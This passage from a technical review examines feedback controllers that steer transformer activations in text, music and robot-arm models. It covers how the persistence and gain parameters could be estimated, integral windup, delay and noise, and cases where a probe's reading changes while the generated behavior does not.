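These experiments provide little evidence about fluency collapse, because the texts had at most 256 tokens and every method used a penalty on repeated tokens. In the ablation, even the version without feedback repeated itself no more than the unsteered model. The results are good evidence that well-placed pushes do less damage per unit of control, but they don't show whether feedback prevents damage that builds up over a long text.

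### Were φ and g measured?

Eshraghi and colleagues assume that φ and g are constants and report no estimates of either from real generations. They note that users with such estimates can check any choice of gains against the theorem. Their sweep over different gains shows how the controller behaves in practice but does not give the values of φ and g.

The random gate makes g and φ fairly easy to measure. Researchers could compare pairs of tokens with the same current reading, where only one of the two happened to get a push. The average difference in the next reading is g. The relation between current and next readings among the unpushed tokens gives φ. An evaluation of 300 prompts with 128 tokens each contains about 38,000 tokens, which should be enough to estimate g to within roughly 0.02 standard deviations.

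Such data could also show where the linear model fails. If the same push moves the next reading by 0.3 at some kinds of tokens and by 0.05 at others, g is not constant, which could explain why the choice of tokens matters. If readings ten tokens later depend on more than the current reading, a single persistence φ is not enough to predict them.

### Controlling pitch and duration in music

Prokopiou and colleagues built a token-level controller for their music transformer that varies the strength of the steering rather than the probability of applying it. The model generates one musical event at a time, each with a pitch, duration and instrument.

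The method needs feedback because of an unusual form of saturation at the low end. It adds the steering vector to the output of a sparse autoencoder and then keeps only the 128 largest features, so a weak push falls below the cutoff and has no effect. When a fixed schedule raised the steering strength gradually from zero, nothing happened at first, and then the full effect appeared in a single step.

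The controller measures the average activation of the 32 features that matter most for the steering vector. Its setpoint rises smoothly over 64 steps. While the features stay near zero, the integral term accumulates the error until the steering is strong enough to pass the cutoff. To prevent windup, the software keeps the accumulated error between −10 and 10, so for pitch the integral term can change the steering strength by at most 0.5. It also keeps the total strength between 0 and 3. Adding the integral term raised the average strength from 0.66, which was too low to pass the cutoff reliably, to 1.14.

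For higher pitch, the controller reached an average of 72.7 semitones with an average strength of 1.15, and constant steering reached 72.3 with a strength of 3. The controller's music was also about 5 percent closer to a reference collection, with a Fréchet Music Distance of 461.9 compared with 487.7 for constant steering. Unsteered music scored 381.5, so the controller still had most of the increase in distance that constant steering caused.

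The lower average strength could explain this advantage, since Prokopiou and colleagues did not report pitch results for constant steering at 1.15. They did compare the two methods at similar average strength when steering toward longer notes, and constant steering worked better. With a constant strength of 1, notes lasted 21.2 ticks on average and 91.3 percent fitted the scale. With the controller, which averaged about the same strength, notes lasted only 18.9 ticks and 84.7 percent fitted. Updating the strength every 16 steps instead of every step did not help, so rapid changes in strength were not the cause.

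Another of their experiments is relevant to whether a shift persists after steering stops. They steered a piece away from its opening, held it there briefly, and then either turned steering off or steered back. The table compares the shift during the hold with the average shift over the next 192 tokens without steering.

| | Shift during the hold | Shift after steering stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pitched pieces, steered up | +18.5 semitones | +11.2 semitones |
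| High-pitched pieces, steered down | −35.4 semitones | −22.2 semitones |
| Short notes, steered longer | +6.5 ticks | +4.5 ticks |
| Long notes, steered shorter | −10.1 ticks | −9.6 ticks |

Between 60 and 96 percent of the shift remained. If it had faded by a constant factor φ per token, φ would be at least 0.994. With φ = 0.9, only about 5 percent would have remained on average. This estimate is rough because it uses pitch and duration rather than the alignment reading, and because register may persist more strongly in music than tone does in text. Still, it suggests that a generated sequence can carry the effect of a push forward for hundreds of tokens. At φ = 0.994, the effect of constant steering would build up to more than 160 times that of one push, unless the response saturated first.

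Steering the music back brought it closer to its original pitch or duration than stopping the steering did. By one measure of recovery, pieces that started high recovered by 66 percent with active correction and 40 percent without it. A controller that can push in both directions therefore has an advantage over a one-sided gate like CLABS when a sequence has drifted too far.

### Controlling a robot arm

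*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026) describes a controller for models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. After each movement, a PID formula turns the error in the arm's height or speed into a value for ten selected neurons. The controller keeps this value between 0 and 20 because stronger interventions had harmed task performance.

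The cap on the integral term matters because the setpoints are out of reach. The target speed, for example, is 30 centimeters per second, more than the unsteered arm ever reached. The error therefore stays positive, and without a cap the integral term would keep growing.

The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

| | Tasks completed, height steering | Average height | Tasks completed, speed steering | Average speed |
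|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71% | 0.79 m | 71% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Constant value of 20 | 27% | 0.76 m | 2% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71% | 0.79 m | 73% | 14.3 cm/s |

The PID controller let the robot keep finishing its tasks but hardly changed the quantity it was meant to control. According to the study, averages hide the effect because the arm spends much of its time low or still while grasping objects. But the study's measure of speed during fast movement was also the same with and without the controller, at 3.0 centimeters per second above the threshold. Constant steering at 20 raised that measure to 4.2 but made the robot fail almost every task.

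A controller that barely intervenes will always look safe. The typical speed error was 16 centimeters per second. If the error entered the formula in those units, multiplying it by the proportional gain of 4 would exceed the cap at once, and the controller would have worked like the constant value of 20. But the robot completed 73 percent of its tasks, so the values in use must have been much lower, perhaps because the software measured speed in meters per second.

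The results were better on a second benchmark, where the PID controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 centimeters per second and the robot completed 46 percent of its tasks, compared with 40 percent without steering. Constant steering raised the speed to 25.2 centimeters per second, but the robot completed only 15 percent of its tasks. Height is the clearest case in which robot feedback preserved the steering effect and avoided most of the loss in task completion. The controller had almost the same effect on height as constant steering, and the robot completed 46 percent of its tasks instead of 13 percent.

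The study's second controller was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both the steered quantity and the finished task. It completed slightly more tasks than the PID controller. Text steering could use a similar reward, but someone would first have to define what counts as a finished task for an open-ended answer.

### Better instruments

Anyone can measure the height of a robot's arm or the pitch of a note. If the arm rises by 10 centimeters, the measured height rises by the same amount, whatever the model's activations are. No comparable instrument exists for fear or politeness in text. A classifier can score a finished sentence, but the score is another model's estimate, and a classifier can hardly score a single word such as "the".

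Researchers can also test an internal reading before relying on it when the true value is known. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a robot's state and actions from the model's activations, and compared the predictions with recorded values. They then used LiSeCo's rule to keep each probe's reading within a chosen interval. In simulation and on a real robot arm, this kept the behavior within the desired limits more often and largely preserved task performance, while adding about 1 percent to computing time.

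A feature can be observable without being controllable. A probe may predict how a robot will grasp an object, but once the gripper has closed, no later intervention can change that choice. Similarly, after a model has answered "Yes", a controller may detect that the answer should have been "No", but it can only affect the text that follows.

### Delay and noise

CLABS measures before it applies a push, so the effect of the push can first be measured one token later. The behavior itself may take longer to appear. A sarcastic sentence can look sincere until its last words, and a controller that needs five tokens to detect sarcasm is responding to the text as it was five tokens earlier.

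Delay makes feedback less stable. In the first-order model with φ = 0.9 and g = 0.2, a proportional controller without limits on its output is stable for gains up to 9.5. This limit falls to 1.7 if each measurement arrives five tokens late, and to 1.1 if it arrives ten tokens late, which is barely above the CLABS default gain. At gains above the limit, the swings would stay bounded because the steering probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1, but the text could alternate between heavily steered and unsteered stretches.

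Noise and delay need opposite remedies. The reading at a single token depends on the word as well as the behavior. For example, "knife" may raise a fear reading in a recipe. Averaging over several tokens reduces this noise. If the noise at each token is independent, a leaky integral with β = 0.2 cuts its standard deviation to a third. But the errors it averages have a mean age of four tokens, which adds delay.

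### When the reading moves but the behavior does not

A controller can hold its reading at the setpoint and still miss the behavior. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, gives an exact formula for a loop that repeatedly adds a push along one direction, assuming that the reading and the true quantity both respond linearly:

e = qᵀê₀ − m₀ − ρ(1 − qᵀ)ê₀

Here e is the true error after T steps, and ê₀ is the error the controller measured at the start. The factor q is the share of the measured error that remains after each step. The mismatch m₀ is the true value minus the reading at the start, and ρ is the relative difference between the true value's response to a push and the reading's.

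Suppose the measured error and the true error both start at 1, and the behavior responds only half as strongly as the reading, so that ρ = −0.5. Once the loop has converged, the measured error is 0 but the true error is still 0.5. A higher gain would make the loop converge sooner, but to the same true error.

Erramilli tested the formula on twelve small transformers with a known target. The predicted errors correlated at 0.95 with the actual ones, although the later layers were not linear. Erramilli edited one activation repeatedly without generating text, so the test supports the formula only for that simpler loop.

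CLABS is partly protected from this problem because its pushes can raise later readings only by changing the words. Methods that measure the activation after the edit lack this protection. *RAPTOR* (2026) adapts the strength until a probe is at least 99.99 percent confident that the concept is present, or absent. It almost always reaches this threshold, sometimes with strengths above 200, but this success rate measures the probe's confidence, not whether the text reflects the change.

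Steering can also change the generated words enough to raise a concept's reading without making the text about that concept. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) steered two reasoning models toward mathematical concepts, then ran the finished text through the model again without steering. On ordinary problems, such as counting the seconds in a week, steering raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge model saw practically no difference in the text. Inserting one sentence about the concept raised the reading by 0.15, and the judge noticed the change. A controller like CLABS could therefore mistake a higher reading for text about the concept.

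One printed example from the fear experiment also supports this. Under both CFP and CLABS, the model continued "Let's be friends!!" with "I'm not a big fan of the word 'fear,'" which mentions fear more than it expresses it. An alignment reading built from features of frightened text may well respond to the word itself, and a classifier may too.

CLABS also uses a single direction both to measure the behavior and to change it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether one direction is best for both purposes. They compared directions ranging from the ordinary difference in means to versions that give less weight to axes along which texts of the same kind vary a lot. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best directions for measuring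 and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means.

A probe and a difference in means can give different vectors, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose film reviews vary greatly in length, and longer reviews also tend to be more positive. A good probe discounts the part of the activation that reflects length, because it makes the reading noisy, while the difference in means keeps it. A controller can use one vector to measure the activation and another to steer it. The CLABS formula allows this, although g would then have to be measured for that pair of vectors.

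Some signals that can be read from a model's activations may be useless for steering. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that activations can contain information that plays no part in the model's choices. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), seven ways of choosing a direction for correct answers all changed the output, but none consistently produced more correct answers. One raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The evaluations were small, but a controller using such a direction would keep changing the output without correcting the behavior.

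The most direct safeguard for text is a second measurement that the controller does not use. Researchers could score each finished sentence with an independent classifier and compare the scores with the alignment readings. If the readings approach the setpoint but the scores do not change, the controller is correcting the wrong quantity. If both improve while repetition increases, the sensor works, but the controller needs a second sensor for fluency.
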